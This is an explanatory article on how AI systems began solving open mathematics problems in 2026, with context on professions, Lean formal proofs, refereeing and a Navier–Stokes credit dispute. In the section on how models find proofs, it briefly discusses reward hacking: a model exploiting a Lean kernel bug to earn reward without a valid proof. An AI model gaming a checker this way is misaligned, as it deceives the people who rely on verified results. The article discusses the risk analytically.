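# How general-purpose AI is changing mathematics and other expert professions

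## What makes a field expert, and how mathematicians work

General-purpose AI is software built around a model that people can use for many kinds of work, such as drafting contracts, translating letters and writing computer programs. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2026 such models began to solve research problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and mathematicians had to ask what their work is for, who should get credit for a result, and whether young people should still enter the field. Software engineers, translators, radiologists and several other professions face related questions. Comparing these professions requires a few terms from computing and sociology, and some knowledge of how academic mathematics worked until about 2025.

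### One model, many fields

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as a system that can perform a variety of tasks and does not specialise in one function or domain. A program that plays Go is specialised and cannot summarise a court judgment, however well it plays.

The range comes from the way developers build the models. In pre-training, the first stage, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. At this stage, a language model mostly practises predicting the next piece of a text. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. The training text contains contracts and algebra textbooks, and a model predicts both better once it has picked up some of the patterns behind them, so nobody has to decide in advance that it should learn contract law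 or algebra.

Developers then refine the model in post-training, sometimes by having people rate its answers. For mathematics and programming, they can also use what the Safety Report calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model gets positive feedback only when its answer is correct. This works because a machine can check results in both subjects without an expert's judgement.

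So a new model reaches lawyers, doctors and mathematicians on the same day, without a separate project for each field, unlike a Go program, which reaches only Go players. But the model's strength across those fields is uneven. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, calls these systems' abilities "jagged" because one system can excel on a difficult test and fail at something basic.

### Tasks, jobs and professions

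An expert field is an occupation or discipline that takes years of training and relies mainly on people with that training to judge its results. Number theory is an example, because hardly anyone outside it can tell whether a paper in the field is any good, whereas a plumber's customer can tell whether the leak has stopped.

AI can affect such a field at three levels, which public discussion often confuses. A task is a single piece of work, such as finding precedents or checking a calculation. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A profession's standing is the pay, trust and authority that its members have as a group. AI may take over a task without eliminating the job, because the other tasks still need a person. It may also leave every job in place for some years but lower the profession's standing, if outsiders stop believing that the work is difficult.

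Librarians went through something like this well before AI. Cataloguing was once an esoteric skill, but after librarians codified it, it moved down to the clerical grades of the profession. Meanwhile, the invention of the school librarian gave librarians new work. The story comes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, whose book *The System of Professions* (1988) is still the standard account of how occupations compete over work. The story also appears in a 2019 review for information specialists, titled *The system of professions* as well.

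Abbott's central idea is jurisdiction, which he defines as "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in Carrigan 2023). Jurisdiction is an occupation's accepted claim to be the one that does and judges a certain kind of work. Courts, employers and the general public can each accept or refuse the claim. For Abbott, abstract knowledge distinguishes professions from other occupations that compete for jurisdiction, because it lets a profession's members redescribe a new problem as one of their own.

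The clergy and the psychotherapists are the usual example. In nineteenth-century America, a person in despair over a marriage or a bereavement might well have turned to a minister. By the middle of the twentieth century, therapists were the authority on such troubles. Ministers still counselled their parishioners, but others now decided what kind of problem a parishioner had. Abbott ends the chapter on this change with a section titled "The Clergy Surrender". However, *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (1980), an earlier paper by Abbott, uses American evidence from 1875 to 1935 to question the common view that psychiatrists inherited these problems from the clergy. Other contests end without a defeat, as when lawyers and accountants, whose work also overlaps, reached a settlement.

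Sociologists have begun to apply the framework to AI. *Reinforce readjust reclaim*, for instance, uses it to examine how journalists can protect their jurisdiction. The framework fits AI imperfectly because Abbott's contestants are occupational groups, which an AI model is not. The rival must be someone who uses or sells the model, whether a technology company, a neighbouring profession, or the client who no longer calls the expert. The 2019 review treats Google's capture of information retrieval from librarians as a similar case. According to the review, the theory can help predict where occupations will clash but not who will win.

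### Problems, proofs and referees

Mathematicians have kept authority over their field with unusual ease because they have an unusually clear standard for what counts as a result. They work on open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has answered. When they expect a particular answer, they state it as a conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (numbers, such as 3 and 7, that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to about four quintillion, but in 2025 mathematicians still did not regard it as settled, because some larger number might be an exception.

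Only a proof would settle it. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted starting points that covers every case at once. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which is twice a + b + 1, so two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Proofs in research papers work the same way but may run to a hundred pages or more.

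Mathematicians can settle disputes that would drag on in other fields because an author can, in principle, spell out each step of a proof until it is a plain application of an agreed rule. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Edward Nelson, who made the astonishing claim in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson accepted the correction and withdrew the claim.

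Everyday practice is looser. An author usually posts a paper online and submits it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it, normally without pay. Klowden and Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, write that referees check line by line mainly when a result is important, and otherwise rely on the "smell" of an argument. Experienced readers look for a clear strategy, a sense of which step is crucial, and a resemblance to methods that have worked before. A small mistake usually doesn't invalidate a paper with these qualities. Errors are still common in the literature, and some never get a published correction.

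The extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks that make up every finite system of symmetries. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). One of its key steps is the unbalanced group theorem. Experts had accepted the classification for decades, and they were right that this theorem is true, but the proof they had relied on was wrong, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*.

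### Formal proof

A formal proof removes the dependence on smell. It is a proof written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. The most widely used language is Lean. Here is a one-line example:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The brackets introduce two natural numbers, a and b. The claim, that the order of addition does not matter, is between the next colon and the sign `:=`. The proof follows `:=` and here only cites `Nat.add_comm`, a result in Lean's library that has its own checked proof. If someone changed the claim to `a + b = a + a`, Lean would report an error, because the cited result does not prove it. A theorem at the research frontier may need many thousands of such lines, but Lean checks them in the same way. Lean cannot check whether the formal claim expresses what the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to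 read the claim.

Until recently, the obstacle to formalising proofs was the labour involved. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating an ordinary proof into formal language takes five to ten times as long as writing the original. Volunteers have reduced this work by building Mathlib, a shared library that lets each project start from results others have formalised.

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes one such project. In early 2024 Maryna Viazovska, who had proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in eight dimensions, began to formalise that proof with Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student. They and their collaborators wrote a detailed blueprint in ordinary mathematical prose, and volunteers translated it into Lean piece by piece. After almost two years, an AI agent from the company Math Inc. completed the job. Avigad, who directs a new American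 institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants wanted to understand the argument better and build tools for later work.

### What a published proof did

Avigad's remark makes sense only if a proof has a purpose besides establishing that a statement is true. Until 2025, a mathematician who published a proof settled a question, earned credit, and showed that a person understood why the answer holds, so nobody had much reason to separate these functions. *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (Thom, 2026) separates them, after an OpenAI model solved a long-standing problem in Thom's specialty, partly using ideas from Thom's earlier papers. Thom writes that a publication used to announce a result, identify who had produced it, and add "something to our human understanding of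 mathematics". Thom compares a formal proof certificate to the detection of a new star, after which astronomers know that something is there but not yet what it is or why it matters.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, adapts Thom's point by listing "demonstrating understanding" alongside the other two functions. This shifts the focus from the readers' understanding to the author's. Both matter, because a proof could fail to help its readers understand and still show that its author was a real expert, which is what a hiring committee wants to know.

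Many mathematicians would put understanding first. The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Gamburd goes further and argues that for three centuries, apart from a handful of contested exceptions, mathematics certified only results that at least one human mathematician understood. This slightly overstates the case. Moradifam (2026) notes in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups even though no single person needs to hold the whole proof in mind. They also accept the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Still, Appel and Haken had devised the strategy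 and could explain it to a colleague, and the mathematicians who proved the classification could each answer for their own part. Before AI systems began to write research proofs, there was always someone who could answer questions about a proof.

### Credit and careers

Mathematicians were not always rewarded for openness. Gamburd recalls that in the sixteenth century Niccolò Tartaglia revealed the solution of the cubic equation to Gerolamo Cardano only under oath, and that Newton sent Leibniz the method of the calculus as an anagram. Mathematicians treated results as property and hid them for protection. After the first scientific journals appeared in 1665, priority came to belong to whoever published first, and mathematicians no longer benefited from secrecy. They now share their results and receive credit through citations, theorems named after them, and sometimes prizes. John Thompson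 received the Fields Medal in 1970 and the Abel Prize in 2008 for work on the classification. Coauthors are normally listed alphabetically, so a publication list does not show who had the decisive idea, and committees rely heavily on letters from senior colleagues who know.

Credit of this kind determines who gets to stay in the profession. Doctoral students spend roughly three to six years, depending on the country, on problems that an adviser has often chosen to be instructive but solvable. This is apprenticeship, in which people learn a profession by doing its easier work under experienced colleagues. The struggle is part of the training. Moradifam describes a student who tries an idea, gets stuck, tries again and slowly discovers what matters. After the PhD, they take one or more postdoctoral posts, which are research jobs that usually last two or three years each and often require a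 move to another city or country. Some postdocs then get a permanent post, in the United States usually after a further probation of about six years. PhD students, postdocs and others without a permanent post are called early-career mathematicians. At each step, a committee reads their proofs mainly as evidence of what they will be able to do next.

### Who pays mathematicians

Universities hire mathematicians largely for their theorems but pay them largely to teach. Avigad gives two reasons why academic mathematicians have jobs. Some students major in mathematics, and, more substantially, departments of engineering, business and computer science need someone to teach their students subjects such as calculus and statistics. Teaching for other departments supports many more posts than the demand for new theorems would. Avigad thinks these courses are at risk too, because students can already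 use AI for the kind of homework that mathematicians have set for decades. He adds that an engineering school may stop sending its students to courses that forbid the tools they will use at work.

Grants pay for much of the rest, including postdocs, conferences and time away from teaching. The National Science Foundation is the main public source of grants for pure mathematics in the United States. It launched Avigad's institute in the autumn of 2025 while the budgets of all its other mathematics institutes were shrinking, which suggests where public money was heading before AI had solved any famous problem. A Quanta Magazine reporter who spent the following months asking mathematicians about AI still found that "fundamental change had not yet arrived".

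Banks, software firms and intelligence agencies employ people with mathematics PhDs, mostly for their skill in modelling and careful reasoning and seldom to publish theorems. AI companies have recently begun to hire them to work on mathematics itself. At Axiom, which develops AI for mathematics, engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The proof is about 43 million lines of Lean.

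## How AI came to solve research problems in mathematics

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and from Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, reaching the gold-medal standard. Olympiad problems are difficult, but the people who set them know the answers, and a gifted teenager can finish one in an hour or two. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

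In between, announcements came so quickly that people often talked past one another about what AI could do. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) puts the claim as a template: some AI tools can do some research tasks, in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Most disagreements about the past year are about how to specify each "some".

### From contest problems to research questions

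The first research problems to attract AI users in large numbers came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand conjectures. Some are central to their subjects, while others are curiosities that hardly anyone had tried. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before AI tools took hold, Thomas Bloom's website tracking the problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026), though mathematicians had settled some of those years earlier without anyone noticing. Language models turned out to be good at finding such overlooked solutions. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by early 2026 about 100 Erdős problems had been marked solved since AI tools took hold, mostly through literature searches.

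That left open whether a model could prove something that was not already in print. Eleven mathematicians designed a test of this in February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers but never posted them, and at first released them only in encrypted form, so the proofs could not have been in any model's training data. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the solutions came out. The organisers set no rules about how much help a person could give a model and did not grade the attempts, so the first round produced no score.

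The organizers of First Proof treated the first round as a rehearsal. For the second, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models repeatedly and manage their work. An academic team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus built one harness, and teams at UCLA and Princeton built the other two. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and writing quality, which is much closer to how a journal would treat a submission. The AI companies chose neither the questions nor the graders.

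### The unit distance conjecture

While the second round was under way, OpenAI announced a result on a problem that many more people had tried. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A straight row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, for any exponent above 1, say 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than n^1.01 for all large enough n.

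In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, which means that the best arrangements beat some fixed exponent above 1 for arbitrarily large numbers of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered the disproof the most significant AI result up to then. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a benchmark of open problems, cites it as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, though an existence proof doesn't show how often AI succeeds.

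### A counterexample that anyone can check

A July result on the Jacobian conjecture needed no panel of experts. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). Some maps cannot be undone. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the output doesn't show which point was the input.

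The Jacobian determinant, computed from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches area near each point. It equals 1 everywhere for the first map and 2x for the second, which varies from place to place and is zero where the plane folds over on itself. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be undone by another polynomial map. The conjecture is that it can, in any number of dimensions.

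Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional map that breaks the rule. Roytburg (2026) covered the result on 21 July in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The same map gives a counterexample in every higher dimension if the extra variables are left unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

A reader can check such a map in moments with algebra software. The reader computes nine derivatives, combines them into the determinant, and sees whether every variable cancels and leaves a constant. By an older theorem, any counterexample must send two different points to the same output, so the reader then substitutes the two points and compares the results.

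The map is much harder to find than to check. A polynomial of degree five or less in three variables has 56 possible terms, so three such polynomials have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nearly all of them have a Jacobian determinant that varies from point to point. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

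More refutations followed within days. The Algorithmic Bridge dates the refutation of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a 30-year-old question about routing goods through a network, to 23 July, and that of a 153-year-old conjecture by James Clerk Maxwell to 30 July.

### Ten problems, then hundreds

On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, ranging from group theory to the mathematics behind some encryption schemes. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, found the arguments, and people then prepared the manuscripts with its help. OpenAI put the total computing cost at about $2,000, at the prices it charges customers for an existing model. Forbes reported, in an article excerpted on Slashdot,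 that each result came with a machine-checkable proof.

The $2,000 covers only the problems that were solved, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had also tried others without success. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the ten solved problems were at most 1 to 5 per cent of those attempted, and pointed out that AI systems had solved only 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list, mostly the less interesting ones.

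In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, and this time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the model wholly or partly solved roughly 9 per cent of them. According to OpenAI's announcement, summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. People contributed little to the mathematics beyond choosing the problems and writing the prompts.

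Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give the most careful early reading of the collection in *On mass-produced math*. By their reckoning, OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and claimed special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result used about three hours of computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The prompts are public for only ten of the results. They also note that 9 per cent is far below the 45 per cent success rate an earlier announcement had led people to expect.

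Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers (cited in Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). It withdrew the three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Leech and his coauthors regard repairs on this scale as normal at the frontier of mathematics. The 17 papers are a small share of the 722, but a day is a short time to find errors in that many. Complete Lean certificates came with 42 per cent of the results, but when Leech and his coauthors wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Five weeks later, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard observed that people had still not run the standard tests on many of the results (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann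 Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

One item in the collection bore directly on what happened next.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that number is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in estimating how many primes lie below a number never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which for a trillion is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals 0) control the irregularities in the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some trivial ones, all the zeros lie on the vertical line at 1/2 in the plane of complex numbers.

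In August, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a new result about the zeros along the way. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the argument, and another member of staff worked with Claude to formalise it in Lean. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was fair at the time, but the October collection included a proof, with a Lean version, that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century to establish any such boundary, according to a survey of the release by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026).

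Six weeks later Alpöge posted his proof of the full hypothesis, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions. He had worked on it with Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had used single prompts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his accompanying note, in which he describes seeing how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steering Claude towards the real problem that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore depended on an expert's judgement about where to look, a competitor's result, and a great deal of mathematics that Claude supplied. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus was projecting a proof in 2035.

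Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean with no written paper. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that the code, though it compiled, was full of rubbish, according to Le Fil IA's *C'était une blague* (2026).

Volunteers took about a day to check the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), set out four tests:

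- The formal statement has to be the right one. Mathlib, the shared library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that statement and not an easier one with the same name. Two independent programs compared them and found a match.
- The proof has to be valid. Lean's own kernel, the small core program that checks every step, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

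The last test mattered more than it would have a year earlier. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel. A large AI-written proof might in theory exploit such a bug, so Breitner had written a new checker, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The volunteers used it on Alpöge's code within weeks of its creation.

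None of this made the argument understandable. Rubinstein ran his own checks and then drafted a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and the short version passed the same checks. Much of the original was evidently padding, though 76,000 lines of code is still a lot to read.

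### How the models find proofs

The companies disclose little about how they built these models, but the main ingredients are fairly clear. One is training on problems whose answers a machine can check. For example, the model might write a hundred separate solutions to the problem of counting the primes below 1,000. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 168. An algorithm then adjusts the connections inside the model so that the steps in successful attempts become slightly more likely and those in failed attempts slightly less likely. Over a very large number of problems, this favours generally useful habits, such as testing small cases or trying a second method when the first stalls. Nobody has to write example solutions or read the attempts, so the developer can continue training for as long as the computing budget lasts.

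This kind of training can reward a flawed solution, because two mistakes can cancel out and still give the correct answer of 168. Research questions also often require an argument and have no final number to compare. Lean addresses both problems because it checks every step of a proof, even for a statement nobody has proved before. But people worried about bugs in Lean's kernel, because a model that exploited one would earn the same reward as a model that found a proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

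Breadth of knowledge also helps AI solve research problems. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that they can miss useful tools in neighbouring fields. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to the October release from more than a hundred mathematicians. One of them, Roman Sauer, found that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart" both used a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from a Quanta Magazine report, thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

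Models can also try approaches that a person would not risk. A doctoral student who spends two years on a hopeless approach may lose a career, and established mathematicians also avoid problems that look hopeless. A model's attempt that costs a few hundred dollars and takes an afternoon carries no such risk. Most of OpenAI's 4,000 problems yielded nothing, and the company could simply move on. Anthropic's August result was a by-product of asking a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that a sensible adviser would not have assigned.

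Running many attempts at once makes success more likely. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Attempts by the same model are not independent, because they tend to share blind spots, so the real gain is smaller. Agents can also divide up a large task. On 4 September Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 33,000 intermediate results (Money Today, 2026). Long proofs suit this approach because they break into smaller statements that different agents can prove separately. But the October results came from single agents, which suggests that by then many open problems no longer required a large team.

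A hundred attempts at a problem help only if someone can identify the one that works. Language models write false proofs as fluently as true ones, and an expert might need days to find the flaw in each. Tsoukalas and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes arguments and Lean, a formal proof checker, rejects the faulty ones. It solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to the summary in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Lean checks only the formal text, so if an AI model writes both a paper and its Lean version, the two can differ and a mistake in the paper may survive. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report that the written and formal arguments for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result do not correspond.

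These ingredients explain why AI progressed so quickly in mathematics and why the Jacobian case was so clear-cut. In that case, an enormous search led to a result that could be checked in moments, which is rare in other subjects.

### Counting the results

Lists of notable successes tend to leave out failures and more obscure successes. The best attempt at a systematic count is *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

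A change of that size can't be an artefact of the choice of cutoff, but the number has limits. Mentions measure fame, so a problem ranks higher if it has a memorable name, a long history and a large field around it, none of which is a good guide to its depth. The list leaves out the thousands of smaller questions that occupy most mathematicians most of the time. The count combines problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance and problems that a model solved from one prompt, so it does not measure how much AI did alone. It also leaves out failed attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already concluded in August that acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to benchmark, and called the rate at which people clear such lists a crude metric.

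djbinder's count gave no support to the idea that AI models are good only at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of what people had produced over the previous decade. In the October collection, Leech and colleagues classed 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. July's headlines had seemed to suggest that counterexamples were the models' main strength, because the Jacobian, Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Maxwell conjectures had all turned out to be false. In August the Fields medallist Tim Gowers published an essay on the broader question, titled *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* The answer matters because a counterexample can only settle a conjecture that is false, so models that could only find counterexamples would be unable to do most of mathematics.

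The impression in July may have arisen because counterexamples are easy to verify. A stranger can post one online and have it confirmed the same day, while a hundred-page proof from an AI model needs either patient experts or a formal version, and formal versions became routine only from August. The models had also improved by the autumn. Neither point shows that AI is equally good at everything, and a model could still be weak at the parts of mathematics that no list of problems captures, such as inventing a definition that later organises a whole subject.

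Lists of problems can also run out. There are infinitely many possible questions, but good ones are scarce, and Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Nobody would learn anything from finding some absurdly distant digit of pi, for example. In his view, people are now using up the fruitful problems in a non-renewable way.

### The load on reviewers

The important change for referees is that AI has made plausible papers much easier to write but no easier to read. Anderson (2026), a professor at Ohio State University who works in algebraic combinatorics, tested this publicly in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. He asked Claude which problems on a well-known list in his field looked most ready to be solved. He then gave three of them to Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT with instructions that contained no mathematics, and followed up with variations on "Keep going!"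 Within a couple of hours, the models had produced apparent solutions to two of the three and written papers presenting them. Anderson has neither checked nor formalised the solutions. But he writes that if an editor had asked him for a quick opinion in the old days, he might well have said the papers were worth refereeing.

Referees who rely on whether a paper looks right are easier to mislead now, because language models trained on a large body of published mathematics can write papers that look right even when they are wrong.

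Anyone with a subscription can repeat Anderson's experiment, and he expects many people to do so. According to METR's August report, submissions to arXiv, the online archive where mathematicians post papers before publication, had doubled in some areas in less than 12 months. That figure includes good and bad papers, whether or not AI wrote them, and it predates the October release. Nothing suggests that the number of referees has grown as fast, and some specialities have very few. One mathematician told Grossman that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work.

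OpenAI's October release, however, left more than 200 results without a complete Lean certificate. Each needs a reader from a small group of specialists, who did not ask for the job and will get little credit for it. A formal proof considerably reduces the work, but someone still has to read the statement and run the tests. The Riemann proof got this attention within a day because the problem is famous, but a minor theorem in combinatorics can't count on dozens of volunteers.

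AI can also do some of the reading needed to check a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added a note saying that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of various AI models.

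## The Navier–Stokes dispute and the use of mathematics as advertising

Late on 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several problems closely related to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Alongside the results he published a statement about how OpenAI had treated the pair, which made the dispute over credit public. Twelve hours later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself. The theorems sound alike, and much of the dispute depends on how they differ.

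### Fluids with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration: differences in the pressure p, internal friction of strength ν, and an outside force f, such as the push of a stirring spoon. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. If ν is zero, the equations become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

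The prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so blowup would mean the equations stop describing the fluid at that point. Friction tends to smooth the motion out, so specialists expected to find blowup first in the Euler equations, which leave out friction.

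Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, asked for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the motion stays smooth forever without an outside force, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Statements C and D are that blowup can happen in those two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed.

C would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth. Anyone could write down a whirlpool that spins infinitely fast at noon and work out what force the equations require to produce it. But that force would normally be infinite at noon too. To prove C, a mathematician has to find a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and friction terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. Even then, A might still be true, because it concerns fluids with no external force.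 Blowup without any force is the stronger result, because it proves C and refutes A.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work in Madrid, had spent several years building such motions by hand. According to Gamburd, when Córdoba was asked what he had to set against ChatGPT and Claude, he answered "Yo tengo a Luis" (I have Luis). As Tao describes their method, they take an existing flow and add a small, localised ripple with a much finer pattern. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, at which point they add a still finer one, and infinitely many such steps fit into a finite time. The force they used was still rough.

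Since September, two groups have released blowup proofs for all the main versions:

| Equations | Outside force | Who released a proof | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Euler | none | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

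### Twelve hours apart

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for about a year on making the force smooth. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration in which neither employer took part. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and Lean accepted the proof a week later. The models' draft was very hard to read, and the pair wanted several more weeks to turn it into a proper paper. Tao wrote that outside events had made them release it far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". Tao still considered the result "a remarkable achievement", and according to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

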